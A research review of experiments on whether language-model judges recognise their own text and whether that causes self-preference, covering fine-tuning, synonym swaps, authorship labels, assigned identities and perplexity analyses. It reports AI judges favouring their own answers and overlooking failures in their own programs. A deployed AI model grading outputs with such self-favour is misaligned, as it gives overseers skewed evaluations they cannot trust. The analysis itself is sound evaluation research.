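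They also trained models on control tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5. A score of 0.5 means no preference for its own summaries.

| Training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
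| Recognition, 2 XSUM examples | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.376 |
| Recognition, 10 XSUM examples | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.489 | 0.421 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM examples | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

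The largest amount of training raised both recognition and preference, even on the dataset it had not used. Models trained on the control tasks showed the same linear relationship between the two. Panickssery and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis, because preference rose when training raised recognition and fell when training lowered it.

The control tasks also suggest a simpler explanation: the trained models may ignore the difference between the recognition and preference questions. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical. Each shows an article and two summaries, and asks for "1" or "2". GPT-3.5 trained on length with CNN/DailyMail articles claimed its own summaries only 17% of the time by this measure and preferred them 19% of the time. Its summaries of these articles tend to be shorter than GPT-4's, so it may have learned to pick the longer summary whichever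 question it was asked. A model that ignored the difference between the questions would have equal scores for recognition and preference. For the versions of GPT-3.5 trained on length, vowels or readability, the two scores never differed by more than 0.02 when the researchers tested them on the collection used for training. For Llama 2, the gap was as large as 0.15, so this explanation fits its results less well.

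Asking about quality in a different format is one way to check for this carry-over. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate single summaries from 1 to 5. They converted these ratings to scores the same way as the yes-or-no answers, so equal ratings give 0.5, and ratings of 5 and 4 give 0.56. The table shows scores before and after training on 500 examples from the same collection.

| Measure | Against GPT-4 | Against Llama 2 | Against Claude 2 | Against people |
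|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, claims of authorship | 0.500 → 0.519 | 0.514 → 0.582 | 0.505 → 0.597 | 0.581 → 0.778 |
| XSUM, ratings | 0.496 → 0.527 | 0.503 → 0.581 | 0.499 → 0.598 | 0.528 → 0.753 |
| CNN/DailyMail, claims of authorship | 0.493 → 0.721 | 0.502 → 0.723 | 0.498 → 0.806 | 0.518 → 0.888 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ratings | 0.492 → 0.494 | 0.502 → 0.512 | 0.499 → 0.538 | 0.516 → 0.625 |

On XSUM, ratings rose about as much as claims of authorship did. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 learned to tell its summaries from GPT-4's but still rated its own no higher. The rating scale compresses differences, so a small preference could be hard to see, but this result is evidence against the idea that recognizing its own summary is enough to make a judge favour it.

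The results for Llama 2 are less useful. The paper's introduction reports over 90% accuracy for this model too, but in the detailed results no Llama 2 trained for recognition scores above 0.80. Some of the figures also contradict each other. One Llama 2, trained always to answer "1", has a recognition score of 0.95 on CNN/DailyMail, although the summary it chose changed with the order in 98% of pairs. When a judge answers "1" in both orders, it gives its own summary a probability of at most 1 when that summary comes first and less than 0.5 when it comes second, so the average for that pair is below 0.75.

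Panickssery and colleagues also tried to rule out the reverse explanation, that models recognize their summaries because those summaries are better. They had judges compare the fine-tuned models' summaries with the original models' summaries. The average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, so training had not made the models better writers. But this check doesn't address the possibility that a judge claims whichever summary it likes best as its own, which could happen without any change in its writing. Panickssery and colleagues say their evidence supports the causal hypothesis but does not prove it.

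### Training models to claim their own or another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues tested quality judgments with a task less similar to the training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B, using 80 examples of each kind of text for training and 20 for validation, and made 20 passes through the data. Half of the examples were the model's own text. Each trained model then ranked several models' answers to each of AlpacaEval's 805 everyday requests. The answers counted as the judge's own came from the model before fine-tuning, so the training could not have changed their quality.

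The table shows how far the judges moved their own answers up after training on pairs of chatbot replies. It also shows the change in how often they preferred their own text when comparing two answers, averaged over four training formats.

| Model | Change in preference for own text, pairs | Places gained by own text in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | +5 points | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | +47 points | 0.45 |
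| Llama 3.1 8B | +31 points | Lost places in five of seven training runs |

After training on single texts instead of pairs, the gains were 0.14 places for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen. Training on other kinds of text, or on replies in the assistant's turn, had weaker and less consistent effects.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to explain, because training made it prefer its own text in pairs but usually rank that text lower in longer lists. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that such a small model may have trouble applying what it learned from pairs to longer rankings. If Llama had come to favour its own writing in general, it should have done so in both tasks. The effect was also strongest for training formats that resembled the judging task, as one would expect if the training mainly taught a way of answering.

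In a further experiment, St. Amand and colleagues separated actual authorship from claimed authorship by training models to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen 3.0 30B's text, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. Qwen, trained to claim the text of GPT-OSS 120B, moved that model's answers up by 0.33 places. The researchers used the larger GPT-OSS model because Qwen could too easily tell the 20B version's text from its own.

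Training that only made the judges more sensitive to style should not have made them favour a particular rival. A judge seems to prefer whichever text it has learned to claim as its own, even if it did not write it. But the training also rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing text that sounds like Qwen, and this habit could have carried over to the ranking without any belief about authorship. Researchers could test this by repeating the training with the same pairs and the same correct answers, but asking which text came from "source B". If Qwen's answers rose just as far in the ranking, the claim of authorship would be irrelevant.

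These training experiments show that developers could make a judge favour its own text, perhaps by accident if they train it on related tasks. They do not show why an untrained judge does so. St. Amand and colleagues also did not measure whether the new rankings were more or less accurate than the old ones.

### Swapping two words

If recognition causes favouritism in ordinary judges, hiding the author should reduce that favouritism. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages of fiction and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. A judge then compared two such answers, one right and one wrong, and Mahbub and Feng kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. They focused mainly on cases where the judge's own answer was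 wrong. In these cases, the correlation between claiming the answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms and left the rival's answer unchanged. The five main judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. The table gives the figures for four additional judges. The recognition figures cover all answers, while the last two columns cover only those the judge got wrong.

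| Judge | Recognized own answer, original | Recognized own answer, two words changed | Chose own wrong answer, original | Chose own wrong answer, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 71.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.1% |

The questions were the same before and after, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. A loss of quality is also unlikely to explain it. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 original answers with the altered versions and found no difference in quality. When the judges compared the same answers but had written neither, the altered words affected their choices much less.

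Even so, the figures fit poorly with recognition as the main cause. Mistral Small identified its own answer only 8% of the time but chose its own wrong answer in almost three-quarters of cases, so it can hardly have favoured these answers because it recognized them. Its preference for its own answers then fell by nearly seven percentage points, while recognition fell by about one.

Swapping words also makes an answer less predictable to the model that wrote it, and a judge may prefer predictable wording. The comparison with outside judges doesn't rule this out, because the original words would be most predictable to their author. The experiment therefore shows that wording affects both which answers a judge claims as its own and which it prefers, but we would also expect this if wording influenced the two judgments separately.

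Hiding the author did not always improve the verdicts either. Overall accuracy, which includes cases where the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of nine judges, with the largest gain (5.4 points) for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 must have rejected more of its own correct answers after the change.

### Rewriting the style of whole answers

When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style, recognition and favour for wrong answers both increased. They had expected this more thorough disguise to work better.

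Their explanation is that the judge chose the answer it agreed with because the answers did not differ in style. A model that would choose option B itself would then both claim to have written the answer defending B and prefer it. Agreement would influence both judgments, so the model could favour its own answer without recognizing it. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument, since the quality checks focused on the synonyms.

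To test whether judges prefer their own style or the option they agree with, Mahbub and Feng had each model write an explanation for the option its rival had chosen. The judge then saw its own option with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's option with its own reasoning. After this swap, the three stronger judges chose the rival's correct option more often, while the two weaker ones did so less often. The stronger judges may have recognized their own writing, but they may also have written more convincing explanations than their rivals.

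In a test with computer code, another model rewrote the judge's faulty programs in a different style without changing their output. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, each compared with six other models. Accuracy in choosing the correct program rose or stayed the same in all 12 comparisons, but recognition did not follow the same pattern. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition score stayed at 14%. Against Phi-3.5 Mini, recognition fell from 33% to 20% and accuracy didn't change. The samples were small, perhaps 20 programs for the comparison with GPT-3.5, so single results mean little. But if the new style had reduced favouritism by hiding the author, recognition should have fallen in the comparison where accuracy improved most.

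### Labels with the names of models

Experimenters can use labels to change what the judge reads about a text's origin without changing the text itself. Panickssery and colleagues asked their preference question again with the source's name in brackets after each summary, and then with the names swapped.

| Judge | Articles | Preference for own summary, no names | With true names | With swapped names |
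|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled with its own name. On CNN/DailyMail, it kept choosing the summary it had written, even when that summary was labelled with another author's name. Most of its preference there must have come from the text, unless it recognized its summary and saw that the name was false. That is possible, since GPT-4 was better at recognizing its CNN/DailyMail summaries than its XSUM ones. Llama 2's scores rose sharply when any names were added, true or false, so the rise did not depend on which author was named.

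A name also gives the judge information about quality. Any judge might prefer "GPT-4's summary" because it sounds like the work of a strong model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues that found this kind of effect. In that study, the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini to be harsh on itself.

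### Labels that say only "yours" or "another model's"

Chae and colleagues avoided names and replaced generated text with selections of story ideas, which have no writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 they would use from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models had distinct tastes.

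The models first scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points. But most of the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. A regression that adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

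This result only partly separates taste from favour. The models chose selections they liked but didn't score them higher than they deserved, so a familiar choice of ideas was not enough to produce a bias. Chae and colleagues suggest that the judges couldn't recognize their own selections. If so, the lack of favour fits the view that recognition causes favour, but it fits equally well with the view that favour normally comes from style, which these selections lacked.

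For the test with labels, the researchers gave each judge 40 pairs of selections. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had previously scored about equally. The judge then scored each selection separately, described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

| Actual source | Label: "your own" | Label: "another language model" |
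|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, whether it was true or false. The actual source made no difference, but the researchers had ensured this by choosing selections with nearly equal scores.

All ten judges gave higher scores with the label "your own" than with the label "another language model". Compared with their scores without labels, six raised their scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Without labels, Qwen3.6-35B had scored its own selections 0.90 points below those of other models, but it also gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own. A judge can therefore be biased towards work it believes is its own and still show no favouritism when it isn't told the author.

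In a second test, the same models judged 90 research proposals after another model had made the style uniform. On scales from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. If the models were generous towards their own work in general, they would have scored feasibility higher too. The label may instead make a model think of what its own proposals are like, or how an author should talk about them.

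These labels come closer than any other design to changing only the judge's belief about authorship. The results support one step of the causal argument, that a judge tends to score a text higher when it takes the text to be its own. They don't show whether the earlier step holds, that a judge recognizes its own text when there is no label.

### Models told that they are a different model

Researchers can change the judge's name instead of the author's. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* after an accidental discovery. GPT-4o strongly associated its own name with good words and its rivals' names with bad ones on its public website, but showed no such preference through the programming interface that researchers use. The website adds a hidden instruction that begins by telling the model it is ChatGPT, and the interface does not.

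Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the instructions that identified the model either by its real name or by the name of its rival in the test. They gave the model a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write one of two model names after each. The table shows the share of words that the model paired in favour of its real name, averaged over 240 queries per condition.

| Model and comparison | No name given | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
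|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | – | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | – | 90% | 12% |

Four more families of open-weight models gave similar results. The preference also followed an invented name, "Kingo", which the models could not already have favoured.

The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that reading a name is enough to make a model like it. In that case, "You are not ChatGPT" should have worked as well as "You are ChatGPT", but it often strengthened the preference for the other model. The second was that the models were playing a part to please the user. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased should then have stopped them, but it made little difference. This second test is weaker, because a model can follow an instruction to be fair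 and still play the part of Gemini. If a model learns its name only from its instructions, it may not even be possible to distinguish playing a part from having an identity.

The assigned name also affected advice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a medical chatbot, a security product built on one of the models, and a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option connected with their assigned name. Most differences were below a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. For example, when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the security product 5.74 with GPT inside and 5.62 with Gemini inside. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated the product 5.60 with GPT and 5.88 with Gemini.

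These tests show that a model's stated identity can determine which names, companies and products it favours, though no model in them judged text it had written. They also raise a doubt about Panickssery and colleagues' experiment with named summaries, in which the prompts called the judge a helpful assistant but did not tell it which model it was. If GPT-4 did not identify itself as GPT-4, it may have preferred summaries labelled as GPT-4's because of the name's reputation.

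### How much favour recognition could produce

The effect of a label can be combined with tests of recognition to estimate how much favour recognition could cause in ordinary judging. Suppose that taking a text to be its own raises a judge's score by L points, compared with taking it to be another model's. If the judge claims a share p of its own texts and a share q of other models' texts, recognition adds L × (p − q) points to the average gap between them. Its recognition accuracy, with own and foreign texts weighted equally, is a = ½(p + 1 − q), so

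added favour = L × (2a − 1)

In the experiment with story ideas, L was about 0.43. When St. Amand and colleagues tested recognition with single texts, the average evaluator was 54% accurate against models of equal strength. At that accuracy, the added favour would be 0.43 × 0.08, or about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. For Claude Opus 4.1, which was 61.5% accurate, it would be 0.10 points. For a judge that was right 90% of the time, it would be 0.34 points.

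These figures are only a rough guide because they combine different models and materials. They are probably too high for a judge that is asked about quality and isn't considering authorship. An uncertain guess about authorship should also affect a judgment less than a label that states the author as a fact. Most of the models in these studies recognized their own texts too unreliably for recognition to explain a large bias, but that could change as models get better at it.

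A direct test would label both answers in every pair as another model's work. Suppose a judge chooses its own answer in 60 of 100 pairs without labels, and independent readers find the two sets of answers equally good. If it still chooses its own answer 60 times with the labels, the preference comes from something in the text, such as the style or the conclusion. If the number falls to 50, the preference depended on the judge identifying itself as the author. The researchers would also have to ask the judge who wrote each answer, because a judge that recognized its own text might disregard the label.

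## Whether familiar wording explains recognition

A judge might both claim a text as its own and prefer it because the wording is close to what the judge would have written. A language model computes a probability for every token it reads, as well as every token it writes. The probabilities of a text's tokens measure how predictable the text is to the model, and perplexity summarizes them in a single number.

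### Low perplexity is not proof of authorship

For a text of n tokens that follows a prompt c, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σₜ ln P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

The average inside the exponential is the model's surprise per token, measured in nats. A model that gave every token a probability of ¼ would have a perplexity of 4, as if each token were one of four equally likely options.

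A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model. The software picked each token according to the model's probabilities, so it rarely picked one with a low probability. Other authors have different habits, and the model assigns low probability to some of their choices.

However, another author's text can have even lower perplexity. Suppose a model writes only two tokens, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its average surprise at its own text is

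−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats

which is a perplexity of 1.84. A second author always writes A. The model's surprise at that author's text is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats per token, for a perplexity of 1.43. If the model claimed whichever text was more predictable, it would claim the other author's text every time, unless its own happened to contain no B.

A model's average surprise at another author's text is the sum of how unpredictable that author is and how far the author's habits differ from the model's. The second part is zero for the model's own text, but a repetitive author can be predictable enough to offset the difference in habits.

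A reader who knew both authors' habits would compare how likely each was to write the text. If the text is ten As in a row, the model would write it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the second author would write it every time. If both authors were equally likely beforehand, the second is now 35 times as likely as the model. If the text contains even one B, only the model can have written it, even though the B raises the perplexity.

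An evaluator computes only its own probabilities. It can account for the other author's habits if it has learned them, but in the individual format it may have no information about who the other candidates are.

### Whether evaluators use perplexity to claim texts

Perplexity can separate a model's text from human text very well if the model is also given the original prompt. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarize 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen one of the model's summaries has lower perplexity than a randomly chosen human summary, so 50% is no better than chance.

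| Model | With the original prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (Mistral) | 99.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1% | 52.3% |

Without the article, a model can't predict the names and facts in a summary, which probably masks the smaller differences in wording. Ministral even predicted the human summaries better than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest Ministral's training data may have overlapped with the collection.

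These results show that the information is available, but an evaluator may not use it. Ackerman and Panickssery checked this in Llama3-8b-Instruct by comparing each text's perplexity with the model's answers about authorship. The second column below is the score the model would have gotten by always claiming the more predictable text. The third is its actual score when reading the texts one at a time. The last column comes from the tests with pairs and should be negative if lower perplexity made the model more likely to claim a text.

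| Collection | Own text more predictable than the human text | Accuracy with single texts | Correlation between relative perplexity and claims, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 80% | 57% | 0.04 |
| XSUM | 54% | 61% | −0.01 |
| Dolly | 64% | 52% | 0.06 |
| Continuations | 99% | 66% | −0.04 |

In three of the four collections, the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone. The near-zero correlation for the continuations is weak evidence, because a model that confidently chose the more predictable text in 99% of pairs might also show little correlation. On XSUM and Dolly, where the human text was often more predictable, a model that relied on perplexity should have shown a clear negative correlation.

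Comparisons with other models support the same conclusion. Llama 3's own news highlights were more predictable to it than Claude 2's in 88% of pairs. Yet when the texts were made equal in length, it could hardly tell its own from those of other chat models. Across all comparisons, the correlations never exceeded 0.16, and most had the opposite sign from what the familiar-wording explanation predicts. Familiar wording therefore does not explain this model's claims of authorship, though the result covers only one small model from 2024.

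### Judges that favour predictable answers

The best-known case for the familiar-wording explanation concerns which answers models prefer, not which ones they claim to have written. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six smaller open models, including two sizes of Vicuna and one of Koala. They saw each pair of answers in both orders and were not told who had written them.

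Their measure compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = agreement when people prefer the judge's answer − agreement when people prefer the other answer

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94%) in which people preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs (42%) in which they preferred the other one. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B also had a clear bias. The other five judges had biases fairly close to zero, and three of these were slightly negative.

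Mistaken votes can inflate this measure when one model nearly always wins. Suppose a judge's answers are better in 95 of 100 pairs, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. On average, they will vote for the other model in 14 pairs, but the judge's answer will be better in 9.5 of those. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for its own answers and 32% of the votes for the other model's, so its measured bias would be 0.67. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs, so mistaken votes may account for part of its bias score.

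Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they counted how often the judge chose the first answer and how often people did. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they could not obtain those models' perplexities. Four of the six remaining judges (both Vicuna models, Koala and OpenAssistant's Pythia model) favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, these four chose an answer about equally often whether or not it was their own.

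Each judge's own answers were, on average, more predictable to it than other models' answers. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own answers because they favour familiar wording, regardless of who wrote it. Judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families also favoured predictable answers more than people did when tested on the same conversations, which contained none of those judges' own answers.

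This is good evidence that some judges favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that predictability causes self-preference. The analysis omits GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias. The Pythia model favoured predictable answers, and its own answers were more predictable to it, so the explanation implies a positive bias, but its bias was slightly negative.

Perplexity may also be a proxy for length. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, so long answers can have lower perplexity per token. A judge that prefers long answers would then seem to prefer familiar wording.

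Wataoka and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that GPT-4's disagreements with people were often about style. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave the list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that advanced models may favour answers that follow their own policies. This explanation is closer to a shared standard of quality than to familiar wording.

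The results for Llama 3 and for these judges need not conflict, because a judge could favour predictable text and still ignore predictability when asked who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose a similar reconciliation. They had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts and measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token before seeing it. Every model was less uncertain while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. They argue that this implicit sensitivity and a model's explicit reports about its own text depend on different mechanisms. But judges' claims of authorship and their preferences are often strongly correlated, so some factor must usually influence both, even if it is not perplexity.

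### Splitting the verdicts by length, perplexity and claimed authorship

Pombal and colleagues had found that judges scoring against a rubric are often more lenient with their own answers. In April 2026, they tested three possible reasons. They split the answers by length, by perplexity and by whether the judge claimed to have written them, then recalculated their ratio within each group. As before, a ratio of 1 means that a judge is equally lenient with its own answers and those of unrelated models.

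The split by length covers 12 judges. The other two cover only the nine open-weight judges, which leaves out GPT-5 and the Claude models.

| Group of answers | IFEval (instructions) | LiveCodeBench (programs) | HealthBench (medical conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the judge's own | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own | 1.02 | 5.32 | 1.10 |
| Most predictable quarter of all answers | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
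| Own answers the judge claimed | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Own answers the judge denied | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

If familiar wording explained all of the bias, the ratio would be 1 when the judge's own answers and the other answers are equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter, it was 1.48 for programs, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. On HealthBench it was barely above 1, and on IFEval there was no sign of bias.

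The judges' own answers rarely fell in the other three quarters, so Pombal and colleagues warn that the ratios for those quarters are unreliable. For example, the ratio for programs in the third quarter is 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

Familiar wording could still play a large role even with a ratio of 1.48. A quarter of the answers is a broad group, and the judge's own answers are probably among the most predictable in it, so the split doesn't match perplexity exactly. Before the split, the nine judges' ratios average 1.11 for IFEval, 1.79 for LiveCodeBench and 0.99 for HealthBench. The researchers may have combined the judges differently, but if the ratio fell from about 1.8 to 1.5, perplexity could explain part of the bias on programs.

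Claimed authorship separated the programs more clearly. When judges claimed to have written a program, they were 88% more likely to overlook a failure in it if it was actually theirs than if another model had written it. When they denied writing it, they were 28% less likely to. The confidence intervals for these ratios, 1.75 to 2.02 and 0.67 to 0.78, are far apart, whereas those on IFEval overlap.

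Pombal and colleagues see this split as support for a link between recognition and favour. But a judge may claim a program because it wrongly judges the program correct. The mix of judges could also produce the difference. GPT-OSS 120B had a ratio of 5.97 on programs, while most of the other open-weight judges were much closer to 1. If GPT-OSS claimed most of its programs and the others denied most of theirs, claimed programs would have a higher ratio even if no judge's claims affected its verdicts.

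One way to separate these explanations is to look at programs by other models that the judge misidentified as its own. If the judge is just as lenient with those, its leniency is associated with identifying a program as its own rather than with having written it.

Length had the largest effect on programs, where the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter to 5.32 for the longest. The researchers suggest that longer programs are harder to judge, which could make judges more likely to repeat their own mistakes.

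### Comparing a text with another possible author

Low perplexity would be a better guide to authorship if the evaluator could compare its own surprise at a text with another author's. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct makes such a comparison. G. instructed the model to play 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare, and to write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each character. The model then read the summaries, either as one of the characters or as its usual assistant, and answered whether it had written them.

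The usual assistant claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. It claimed the librarian's with a probability of 0.89 but the pirate's with only 0.05. To explain the differences, G. calculated how much more uncertain the model was when it read a summary as the assistant than when it read it as the character that had written it:

gap = uncertainty as the assistant − uncertainty as the writer

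The assistant claimed the text less often as the gap grew, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters. A comparison between two authors would produce roughly this pattern. But a pirate's summary is both surprising to the assistant and obviously in someone else's style, so the correlation doesn't show whether the assistant used surprise or style.

The same calculation failed when the model answered as a distinctive character. Comparing its uncertainty as the pirate with its uncertainty as the actual writer did not predict which texts it would claim to have written as the pirate. Comparing with its uncertainty as the usual assistant worked better. G. tried 23 points of reference, and the assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

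G. suggests that the model cannot work out how an arbitrary author would have written the text, so it falls back on its usual assistant, the one alternative always available to it. He calls this explanation speculative, and the evidence for it consists of correlations in one model.

He also found nothing suitable to compare the assistant itself against, not even the model's base version. Most recognition experiments test a model in its usual assistant role, so the proposed comparison doesn't explain how a model would succeed in them.

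### What each explanation predicts

Besides familiar wording, there are two main possible explanations for an evaluator correctly claiming a text as its own. It may have learned how various models write, much as it learned how famous authors write, and which model's name is its own. Or it may have a self-model that includes its writing habits.

Familiarity and self-knowledge aren't sharply distinct, because the probabilities a model assigns to a text are a fact about that model. Li and colleagues say recognition in AwarenessBench rests on statistical regularities rather than memory, yet they also call it a "minimal self-model of authorship". But an evaluator can infer from low perplexity only that a text is predictable. To use low perplexity as evidence of authorship, the evaluator must also have learned that predictable text is likely to be its own.

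The explanations make different predictions for four kinds of text:

| Text | Familiar wording | Learned knowledge of styles | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own text, paraphrased by another model | Claims it if the new wording is predictable | Credits the paraphrasing model if it knows that model's style | Claims it if enough of its own habits survive |
| Dull, predictable text by another author | Claims it | Denies it if it knows the style as someone else's | Denies it if its own habits are missing |
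| Text by a sibling, a model from the same family | Claims it about as often as its own | Names the right family but confuses the two models | Denies it if it knows how its own version differs |
| Text by a newly released model | Claims it if it is predictable, whatever the release date | Credits an older relative, even when the new model is the evaluator itself | Denies it, but recognizes its own text even when it is new itself |

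Researchers have tested these predictions only in part.

After Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a judge's answer, the judge identified the answer as its own less often. When the judge paraphrased its rival's answer, recognition and favour both rose. These results fit all three explanations, and the researchers did not report how perplexity changed.

Experimenters would need to measure how predictable each text is to the evaluator, because paraphrasing can make a text more predictable. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three language models rewrote personal narratives. The texts' perplexity, measured with the older model GPT-2, fell by 23% when GPT-5.4 rewrote them, 9% with Claude Sonnet and 5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an evaluator claims texts as its own because their wording is familiar, it should claim human texts more often after any rewrite that makes them more predictable to it.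 If it relies on a self-model, its claims should increase mainly when it did the rewriting itself.

G. gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passages it had memorized, including Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. The model predicted each next word with very high confidence, yet its probability of claiming to have written these texts was near zero. Predictability alone therefore isn't enough to make this model claim a text.

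But the model has learned who wrote the Declaration of Independence, and this information could override any effect of familiarity. Routine text that the model has never seen, such as an email confirming a meeting, would be a stricter test. The model also attributed its base version's summaries to itself about as confidently as it did its own summaries, a mistake that a detailed self-model should have prevented.

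*Text by related models.* Llama3-8b-Instruct's own news highlights were more predictable to it than those of the older Llama 2 13B in only 46% of pairs, compared with 88% for Claude 2. If the model relied on familiar wording to recognize its own text, it should have done well against Claude 2 and failed against Llama 2 13B. It did poorly against both once the lengths were equal, which counts against familiar wording as the explanation.

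Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B was even more lenient with programs by GPT-5, the only related model in the study, than with its own. The leniency ratios were 8.95 for GPT-5's programs and 5.97 for its own, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. If the leniency came from recognizing its own work specifically, GPT-OSS 120B should have favoured its own programs more. But GPT-5's errors are also harder to spot, which could explain the higher ratio.

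*Text by new models.* The best evidence supports the view that evaluators rely on learned knowledge of styles, since the newest ones almost never name a recent model exactly, even when they wrote the text themselves. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern with human authors. They asked models to rate their familiarity with each writer from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified 1% to 4% of texts by writers they rated 0, and 58% to 61% of texts by writers they rated 3. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so the ratings probably reflect how much each writer appears in training data that the models share.

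Familiar wording should also have given these evaluators an advantage with their own texts, because only the author computes the probabilities that produced a text. They showed no such advantage when naming the developers of AI-written texts. But Desai and colleagues did not ask the evaluators whether they had written the texts, and a model might use familiarity only when asked that.

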